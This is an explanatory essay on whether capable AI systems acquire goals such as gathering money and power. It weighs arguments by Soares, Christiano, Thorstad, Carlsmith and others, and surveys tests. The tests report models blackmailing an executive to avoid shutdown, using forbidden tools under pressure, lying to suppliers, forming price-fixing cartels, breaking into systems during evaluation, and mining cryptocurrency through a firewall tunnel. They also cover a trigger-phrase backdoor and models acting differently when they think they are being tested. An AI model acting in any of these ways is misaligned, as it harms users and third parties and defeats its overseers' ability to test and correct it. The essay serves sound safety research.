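The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to see what people meant by an instruction. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint, which he calls the "wise fool problem". He says that in many arguments about dangerous AI, a system is assumed to be capable of sophisticated planning and reasoning, but is then modelled as something so simple that it could hardly represent the reasons against harming people.

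This argument is persuasive about mistakes. When the lamp shop's owner says "make it pay", an assistant with common sense knows that the owner does not want to sell lamps that catch fire. Better common sense therefore makes an assistant less likely to make mistakes.

The argument is much less persuasive about inclination. Rob Bensinger put the reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. The ability to understand a norm doesn't guarantee an inclination to heed it. A fraudster, for example, has to understand customers rather well, including which promises they rely on and how long they will wait for a parcel before they complain.

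Thorstad also separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should simply assume that a more advanced system would fail to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. He thinks anyone who claims that it would see this but not be motivated by it needs to argue for that claim. Anyone who expects it to be motivated needs an argument too, because being able to predict what people will disapprove of does not by itself make a system avoid it.

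Common sense does help an assistant that already tries to do what its owner means, because understanding the owner better makes it behave better. But that inclination came from training rather than from common sense, and the owner still needs to know whether the training worked.

### Wanting things in order to finish

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the worried claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, people were pointing out that language models did not seem to want anything, and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning runs like this:

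1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach the one it started with.
3. A system that succeeds must therefore keep returning to its target, whatever gets in the way.
4. To keep returning to a target like this is to want it "in the behaviorist sense".

The fourth step defines wanting by how a system behaves and makes no claim about feelings. In an illustration Soares borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants to win in this limited sense, since it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays. Wanting comes in degrees, and Soares expects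 systems to show more of it as they get better at long tasks.

The shop's assistant has to do some of this too. If the supplier goes bankrupt in November, the assistant must find another one rather than take up a more interesting project. Soares says the connection between competence and wanting seems almost tautological to him, and he is close to right about this kind of wanting.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accused Soares of sliding from a harmless meaning of "want" to a dangerous one. A system may be good at working out which action would produce the most X, but equally good at doing the same for Y when asked, with no lingering attachment to X. Its user can then change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk, however, depend on people being unable to control what a system wants or to find out by testing it.

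The owner could test for the difference by telling the assistant in January to sell the remaining stock and close the shop. The manager, which raises money only for its assigned tasks, would pursue this new target as stubbornly as it had pursued profit. The saver would look for ways to keep the shop open or hold on to its reserve. Soares's four steps show that long tasks need a manager, but not that they need a saver.

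One participant in the discussion replied that a want people can see and control is still a want. On this reading, Soares had argued only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and whether people will be able to control the wants of future systems is a separate question. This defense makes the claim much weaker. Christiano answered that if this was the point, it would be clearer to show people language models pursuing goals, since the models were already doing so.

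Another exchange concerned whether a system needs a long-term aim to complete a long task. Soares had argued elsewhere that the world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a whole plan in advance, just as a chess program cannot list all its moves before the game starts, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. A critic replied that a person could ask for a good next action at every step. In the critic's example, a human reviews an AI's work on a six-month project an hour at a time and rates each hour by how much it seems to help. An AI trained on these ratings might want a good rating for the hour without wanting the project's final result. However, reviewers cannot always tell which steps will help in the end, so such a system might do less well than one trained on results.

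Christiano expects more powerful systems to want things more, but he attributes this to success in training rather than to the length of the task. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly comes with it. If he is right, evaluators should worry more about how developers trained a system than about how long it can work.

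In 2023 both sides were talking mostly about future systems. The best models of 2026 can keep a simulated vending business going for a year, which fits Soares's first three steps. This result does not settle the dispute with Christiano, because the simulation has one fixed target and so cannot test how easily a system would switch to a different one.

### Wanting something other than what was asked

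Christiano's objection is reassuring only if the system wants what the prompt asks for. Soares doubts that it will, though he admits to giving even less argument for this. He compares the system to early humans, who behaved as if they wanted as many descendants as possible but actually wanted good meals, warmth and admiring friends, which usually led to descendants. The difference became obvious when people invented birth control. An assistant might likewise perform well in training because it wants something that usually goes with doing the job. Such an assistant would try to get round its owner's attempt to shut it down, as it would any other obstacle.

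Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, explain in more detail how this could happen. They distinguish goals about outcomes from constraints on conduct, using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing tells you about another. A goal is about outcomes if

I(early actions; success | later state) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Once you know how things turned out, learning how the system got there tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. The owner can check a profit target from the December accounts alone. To check whether the assistant was honest, the owner would have to read its emails, because honesty is a constraint on conduct.

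Developers usually want a system to combine a goal with constraints, such as making money legally and ethically. In one of Barnett and Gillen's examples, a system in training tries to steal from people's bank accounts, and the developers penalise it. The system might then learn the combined goal, or it might learn the goal of making money plus a separate mechanism that rejects actions that look like stealing. The two versions behave identically in training. In a later task, the second might get round the mechanism by hiring someone else to steal.

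A false belief could also hide a bad aim, so that a system behaves worse once it learns the truth. Suppose a system learns to solve puzzles and can cheat the program that checks its answers. Penalties for cheating might make it dislike cheating, or they might make it believe, wrongly, that cheating doesn't work. In the second case, it may start to cheat if it later discovers that cheating does work.

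The example most relevant to resource acquisition is a system trained to run a factory. Influence over the employees helps it run the factory well, so training rewards it for gaining influence. It may come to value influence partly for its own sake, because doing so would not have changed its behaviour in training. An assistant that always needed money to do well could come to value money in the same way, and would then have the saver's aspiration.

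All three examples are hypothetical. They show that good behaviour in training is compatible with several different aims, but not how often training would produce a bad one. The number of possible aims is a poor guide to how often that happens, because training does not pick one at random. Barnett and Gillen accept that an aligned powerful AI is possible, but think current training methods are too imprecise to make one likely. A reviewer of Soares's post pointed out that a system, like a person, can want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity may be strong enough to prevail when the two conflict.

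### From a lasting goal to a reason to get money

Suppose a system does end up with a lasting aim that sounds harmless, such as cataloguing every lamp ever made. The work takes computing power, access to archives and probably some paid help, and it stops if somebody switches the system off. Money and survival are therefore useful to the system, and they would be equally useful if it wanted to cure a disease or defraud pensioners. This overlap in what serves different aims is called instrumental convergence. It relies on the same observation as the argument that many tasks share subtasks, but it concerns what a system has reason to do rather than what it can do.

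Thorstad finds two claims in a well-known statement of the idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Some things, such as resources, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

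The first claim is hard to deny. The second does not follow from it, because an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger than the second. Most people want to be paid each month, but few would harm others on a large scale for money, and hardly any want to rule the world.

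A lasting goal does give a system reason to prepare for surprises. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, illustrate this with two people on their way to an airport. If the bus breaks down, the one with money for a taxi can still get there. They call being able to achieve your goal however things turn out "goal robust power", and distinguish it from "resource control power", which is control over the things that matter to humanity, such as money, oxygen or other people's decisions.

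A system with a distant goal will usually seek the first kind of power, but it need not seek much of the second. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, a mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. A system whose goal is to calculate π might want to take over every chip factory, or it might decide that a healthy economy, full of people designing better chips, is a safer source of computing power. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that without knowing the system's goal and its other abilities, we should be unsure whether it would seek dangerous amounts of resources. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AGI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They do not derive this number, but it is far too high to ignore.

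Even the shop's manager has reason to keep a modest reserve against surprises. A system whose goal has no end date has more surprises to prepare for, so it has reason to want a larger reserve, perhaps one the owner cannot touch.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known mathematical version of the argument in 2021. In a simple illustration, an assistant can either shut itself down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and later choose between outcomes B and C. We know only that it gives three points to its favorite outcome, two to the next and one to the last, so there are six possible rankings.

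| Ranking, best first | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Shut down |
| A, C, B | Shut down |
| B, A, C | Stay on |
| B, C, A | Stay on |
| C, A, B | Stay on |
| C, B, A | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. The assistant can score an average of 2.67 points if it stays on, compared with 2 if it shuts down.

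The theorems generalise this. Suppose the futures that one choice leads to include, after some relabelling, all the futures that a second choice leads to. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards to outcomes, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that never changes, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorems do not prove this.

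Thorstad argues that counting shufflings of rewards gives little evidence about what real systems will do. A person could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts, helping would come out best in only a quarter of the cases, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to attack her. Developers do not choose rewards at random either, so we need to know how systems turn out when people are trying to make them safe.

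He also shows how easily the count can change. His Dreamland problem replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the system counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains eight outcomes, and staying awake leads to two. If we shuffle the rewards among these ten outcomes, each has the highest reward equally often, so 80% of shufflings now favour going to sleep. A sophisticated system might treat the eight dreams as one because they are much alike, but then we have to ask what the system values and can no longer rely on counting. If it would treat them as separate, developers could make it harmless by offering it Dreamland.

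An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and includes a superintelligent agent that tries to maximize their total value by its own standards. Suppose changing one region would lose the agent at most five points, and the resources there would gain it eight points elsewhere. The agent's best plan is then to take resources from that region. If it does not care about the region at all, its best plan is to take them for any gain elsewhere, however small.

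Thorstad does not find this surprising. He cares little about coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. The danger depends on how much the agent cares about the region where people live, which the theorems do not establish. He adds that designers could make the agent care about it a great deal. But developers shape a modern AI system's values by rewarding behaviour and hoping that the right values result, since they cannot set those values directly. Barnett and Gillen doubt that the right values will result. The theorems therefore do not settle the main disagreement, which is over how well training can shape what a system values.

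### When a system would act on the reason

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the other conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally seek power in a harmful way. He discusses the extreme case, world takeover, but means them to apply to milder cases too, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown. The table applies them to an assistant that could move some of the shop's money into a secret account of its own.

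| Condition | How the assistant might fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| It can plan | It cannot work out how to open the account |
| Planning drives what it does | It could write such a plan if asked, but it handles payments by routine |
| It carries its plans through | It opens the account and then loses track of it |
| It considers the harmful plan | Taking the money never occurs to it |
| It cares about outcomes in the world | It cares only about following its instructions properly |
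| It looks far enough ahead | It cares only about today's orders, and the money would take months to be useful |
| It prefers the harmful plan to the best harmless one | It would rather run a thriving shop, dislikes deceiving the owner or expects to fail |

The first two conditions are easy to confuse. Carlsmith points out that a language model might be able to produce an effective plan without planning what its own words will achieve. An evaluator who asks a model how to hide money is testing the first condition. To test the second, the evaluator has to watch what the model does when it has money to handle.

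A system can fail to consider a harmful plan because it has no inclination towards it or because it isn't clever enough to think of it. Someone fetching a coffee does not think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. Carlsmith illustrates the second case with a sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour but would gladly do it if the idea came up. An AI like the sociopath might pass many tests, but a cleverer version with the same inclinations would think of the harmful plan and carry it out.

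An assistant that can run a shop for a year probably meets most of the first six conditions, because they describe what the owner is paying for, so the last condition matters most. Suppose the assistant values the best harmless course at 90 points, having the secret account at 100, and getting caught at zero. It should take the money only if its chance of success is above 90%. If its dislike of deceiving the owner lowers the value of success to 95 points, the chance must be above 90/95, or about 95%.

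But if the assistant is certain to succeed, it will take the money in both cases, because 95 is still more than 90. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover depend heavily on this sort of certainty. In those arguments, the system is so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways, so it need not fear failure and can find a route that none of its inhibitions rules out. A satisfying alternative and a moderate dislike of deception may be enough to deter a weaker system. Greater ability can therefore lead a system to act on a preference it already had.

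### Competence without aims of its own

Some researchers would avoid the problem by designing systems that are very capable but have no lasting aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes getting general ability from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. He argues that people could have superhuman help with almost anything, including developing new services, without building a single general agent.

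Drexler's main example is machine translation. A good translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and what makes people laugh. But its task is to turn one piece of text into another, and broad knowledge does not give it an inclination to do anything else. Drexler argues that strongly optimizing a system for one task can even make it safer, provided that the task is limited in time and scope and the system is penalized for using resources. Similarly, a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out everything that would slow it down.

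Restricting which other services each service can use would add protection. A system that organises food production has good reason to use a delivery service, but a request for help with making nerve poisons should set off an alarm. Drexler also suggests training models to predict which actions people would approve of, and using them to check the plans of other systems. This is a practical way to handle a system that understands what people want but doesn't act on it. The planning system need not be inclined to follow people's wishes, as long as another system predicts their approval accurately and can block the plan.

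In the lamp shop, one service might forecast demand, another write advertisements and a third pay invoices up to a limit. A secret account would not help with any of these tasks. But if the supplier went bankrupt, somebody would have to change all three together. If the owner did this, no AI would be managing the shop. A service that did it would have to keep returning to the goal of making the shop profitable, as Soares describes. Drexler himself warns that unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks.

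AI has not developed quite as Drexler expected. He thought efficient development would strip out abilities a task did not need, so that a good translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Companies now sell general-purpose models that translate, write software and run simulated businesses. An owner can still give such a model a small task, little information and a low spending limit, but the model keeps the abilities the task does not need.

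Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a design called Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The shop's owner could ask it which supplier was most likely to deliver on time, then place the order. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm, much like Drexler's models of approval.

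Soares's point about chess applies to any system that only answers questions. The shop's owner would have to consult it again whenever something changed. If, to avoid this, the owner connected it to the shop's bank account with instructions to act on its best answers, the combination would be an agent. But the part that answers questions might still have no aim beyond answering well, and the owner could disconnect it.

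The more serious objection is that some tasks are too hard for these designs. Barnett and Gillen have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, where people can describe success but not the steps that lead to it, and the obstacles are new and varied. Working out an answer to every possible obstacle in advance would take an enormous amount of computation. A system needs far less if it stores the outcome it is aiming for and works out what to do as each obstacle appears.

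Such a system would also have to learn facts and skills that nobody had when its developers trained it. Barnett and Gillen think it would have to choose what to learn itself, because a person choosing for it would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge, and would slow the work down. They are interested in systems that speed up research 30 times, so that a project that would take people 30 months takes one. If human reviewers needed two months to approve the system's choices, it could not reach that speed however fast it worked.

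This is a good argument that very ambitious projects need a system which chooses its own means. It does not show that the system needs goals of its own, since it could choose what to learn only to serve the assigned project. To conclude that such a system would be dangerous, Barnett and Gillen rely on their other claim, that training is likely to produce the wrong goals. They also accept that AI can be safe and economically useful for easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple software.

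Levinstein and Rushing expect firms to be under considerable economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals well. That pressure could affect even a lamp shop. Running one is much closer in complexity to simple software than to the Manhattan Project, and the owner could probably manage with bounded services and a few decisions each morning. But if a competitor lets its AI assistant reorder lamps overnight, an owner who insists on approving every order may run out of stock first.

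## Inclinations observed in tests and in use

Researchers have found large differences in how models of similar ability behave when given the same opportunity to do harm, which suggests that inclinations don't simply follow from competence. They have also found that a single model can behave very differently from one situation to the next, which makes it hard to say what its inclinations are. Most of these findings come from tests and simulated businesses, but a few were accidental.

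### Giving every model the same harmful tool

When a model does no harm in a test, an evaluator may not know whether it was unwilling or unable. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) addresses this by giving models simulated tools that would do the harm for them.

In each scenario, the model has a task to finish and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The model's instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The harmful tool needs no input, so any model that can call tools can use it. The safe tool always fails, with an error message saying that the fault is in the tool's underlying software, not in anything the model did.

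The model then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure to finish. The early ones come from automated systems and the last ones from executives or board members. There are six kinds of pressure: lack of time, financial losses, lack of computing resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Combining these with 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tests, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, including acquiring resources.

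A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, so lower is better.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
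| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the harmful tool more than six times as often as Claude. An evaluator who tested them only without pressure would have missed this difference.

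The most worrying results are in the last column, where Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and warnings unchanged. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled. By Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, a change of wording alone should make no difference to a model that is trying to avoid harm, so part of this apparent inclination was only a tendency to avoid alarming words.

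When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the results.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' places on LMArena, a ranking of general ability based on people's votes. They found a correlation of about 0.10, which would account for only 1% of the variation between models, and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. The paper is inconsistent about whether the correlation is with harmful choices or with safe ones, though this matters little when the correlation is so small. The sample size is a bigger problem. With only twelve models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the study does not rule out a substantial relation in either direction.

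Individual models provide better evidence that inclination is independent of ability. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rank high for general ability, but under pressure Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. Highly capable models can therefore behave very differently in the same situation.

These percentages do not predict how often a model would do harm in ordinary work. A test can last 156 turns, and one lapse fails it. If a model had an independent 1% chance of giving in at each of the 13 levels of pressure (including no pressure), it would fail about 12% of the tests. The model also has no permitted way to finish the job. It can send messages but receives only an acknowledgement. In ordinary work, a shop assistant whose payment system fails can usually phone the owner.

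The models' explanations suggest that most used a harmful tool to complete the assigned task. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the reasons models gave, and the most common was that the task required the tool. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

### Changing one model's inclinations

Claude and Gemini differ in many ways besides their inclinations, so a cleaner experiment changes how a single model tends to behave while leaving most of its ability intact. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found a larger effect than they expected.

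"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some of these praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

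In the control conditions, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The second group had practised writing much the same flawed code as the misaligned models, so the skill alone cannot explain the misalignment. The two groups differed in whether writing the code meant deceiving the user.

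*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and interprets it as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 with other narrow subjects, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. The version of Betley and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in January 2026 included rates as high as 50%.

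The effect on the models' ability is less clear. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that their models' answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in the earlier work. So a model can become broadly misaligned without becoming incoherent. But a model could remain coherent and still get worse at mathematics or long tasks. The stronger reason to think that most of the ability survived is that 6,000 examples are very little training compared with what the model had before.

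These experiments show that a developer can greatly change a model's inclinations with very little training. They are weaker evidence that the models acquired an aspiration. A model that says it would enslave humanity has expressed an aim, but most of the questions gave it no opportunity to act on one. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studying the effect found internal patterns associated with villainous characters and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. These findings fit a model playing a role better than one with a lasting aim.

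Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. Evaluators who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down and replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

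Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway, which shows that a model can understand a norm without following it. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, harmful behaviour became much less common but did not stop. Such instructions are therefore worth writing, but an owner can't rely on them.

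The researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the model's only way to protect itself or its goal, and had put the embarrassing fact where the model would find it. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% measures what Opus 4 did in one contrived situation and doesn't show a general readiness to blackmail people.

Newer models have done better in at least one test of whether they stay within their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has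 in public use, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

Astra is more capable than its predecessor but did no worse on this test, which suggests that inclination to overstep does not rise automatically with ability. However, the company designed the test itself, around a known failure. Training aimed at that failure could produce a score of zero without making the model more restrained in other situations.

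### Business conduct

The lamp shop's owner would care less about blackmail than about how the assistant treats suppliers, customers and competitors. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, models have many chances to cheat them.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, took many of these opportunities. Claude World, an unofficial website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had been buying from the supplier's competitors. It also avoided paying refunds, and at the end of the year it listed this among its successful strategies. In the Arena, a version with several competing agents, it organised a price-fixing cartel. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated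 months later.

Conduct varied among later models in the same family. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception and sought power over others, but that the company found neither in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old tactics. Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote from a rival distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate his prices.

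In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4. If Opus 4.8 also had 12 runs and the two models were equally inclined to collude, Fable 5 would lead by at least this much about one time in 20. The difference is probably real, but the samples are small.

Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, adds that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this for a week while Kimi's two rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business unprompted, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena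 runs.

Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break the Sherman Act, the American law against such agreements. TechRepublic reports that the model later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, proposing minimum prices and a division of products between competitors.

A model can be very good at running the Vending-Bench business without deception. By Andon Labs' account, GPT-6 Astra got the top single-agent score without lying. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with what Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) calls clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This second example is weaker because the article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in the result, although he was citing Andon Labs. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but developers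 do not have to accept poor performance to get an honest shop assistant.

Most of this misconduct looks like a way to carry out the assigned task, which is to make as much money as possible. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that also threatens to shut down agents that underperform. Giving false quotes, refusing refunds and making competitors dependent on the agent all raise its final balance or protect it from shutdown. Nobody requested the wholesale business, but it too served the goal that Andon Labs had set.

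The simulation can show which means an agent is willing to use, but not whether it wants to accumulate money, because the agent's goal never changes. An owner still has good reason to worry about an assistant that lies to suppliers, even if it lies only for the shop's benefit.

Training is still part of the explanation. Models with much the same instructions behaved very differently, so the instructions alone cannot account for the lies. Something in Anthropic's training made Opus 4.8 less willing to deceive than Opus 4.7, and something changed again with Fable 5. The published results do not identify the cause in either case.

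The same good behaviour can also come from different inclinations. When Opus 4.8 declined to join a cartel, Andon Labs found that fear of the consequences was part of its reasoning. A human trader who avoids price-fixing only because of the fines might fix prices in a country that never prosecutes. An AI assistant with only that kind of motive would need monitoring in the situations where it was least likely to be caught.

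### Mining cryptocurrency during training

In all these cases, the researchers had set up a situation to see what would happen. The developers of ROME, an AI agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba, were not testing for misbehaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report mainly about training the agent to write software and use tools, describes what happened.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

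The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one instance, the agent connected from an Alibaba server to an outside computer in a way that can let someone through a firewall. It also diverted some processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The developers state that no prompt asked for either action and that the tasks did not require them.

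The agent gathered resources, as the saver from the lamp shop did, but there is no good reason to attribute an aspiration to it without evidence that it did so for an end of its own. The developers call its actions "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and error, which suggests that they served some further purpose, but do not say what that purpose was. Mined coins are useful only to someone who can keep and spend them, and *Let It Flow* does not report whether the agent had a wallet, tried to use the proceeds or went back to mining when its task changed.

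The mining is also hard to explain as a means to the assigned tasks, since it used up processors and, according to the developers, the tasks did not need it. It seems most likely to have been a training artefact. The agent had learned from a million software repositories and many recorded terminal sessions, and it tried out many actions in training. It may have tried a familiar sequence of commands that happened to fit the situation, and training may have failed to discourage it. This could still be the explanation even though the mining recurred across runs, because a habit that a model has already learned can show up in many runs.

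This remains a guess, because the developers published neither the logs nor a count of the incidents. But the case is good evidence for the narrower claim that an agent able to acquire computing power did so without being asked. That harms whoever pays for the processors, whether or not the agent wanted anything.

The developers responded by writing training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job in which altering protected system files looks like a shortcut, and training the agent on examples of resisting them. They treated the problem as one of inclination and did not try to make the agent worse at running code. They have not reported how often the agent misbehaved afterwards, so the case is not yet evidence that this approach works.

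### What a model takes the situation to be

A test of inclination predicts what a model will do in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. One reason it might not is that it can often tell when it is being tested. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher interviewed in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), said that current models have a good grasp of what and where they are, including whether they are being trained or tested. Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" while running its vending machine.

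A model's belief that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks the suppliers are imaginary may lie to them as freely as a person bluffs at poker, which would make it look worse than it is. A model that suspects it is being examined may also behave better than it otherwise would. In a version of the blackmail study that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. These figures do not prove that the belief caused the difference, but they are what one would expect if it did.

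Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs warns against taking comfort from the poker comparison. According to TechFeed, he says people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A model that treats everything as a game might also lie to a real supplier. ROME's training exercises involved real processors and a real firewall.

Different test conditions can also make careful evaluators disagree about the same model. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of broken truces and false quotes. Both could be accurate, because Anthropic's audit and a year of competition for money put a model in very different situations, and neither result alone measures how honest Opus 5 is.

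Role-play also makes these results harder to interpret. PropensityBench assigns each model a job in a fictional workplace, and the blackmail study gives it a company's inbox and a plot much like a thriller's. A model trained on a lot of fiction may continue the story as such stories usually go. In a real company, the email would harm the executive equally whether the model was scheming or imitating a scheming machine. But the distinction matters a lot for predicting what a model will do, because the imitation should stop when the situation no longer resembles the story.

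An evaluator can reduce these problems by changing one feature of a test at a time. If a model lies to suppliers only when its prompt threatens shutdown, the threat is probably part of the cause. If it also lies for a small profit when honesty carries no penalty, a general inclination to deceive becomes more likely. Renaming the tools in PropensityBench was a test of this sort, and it revealed a weakness that was not visible in the original scores.

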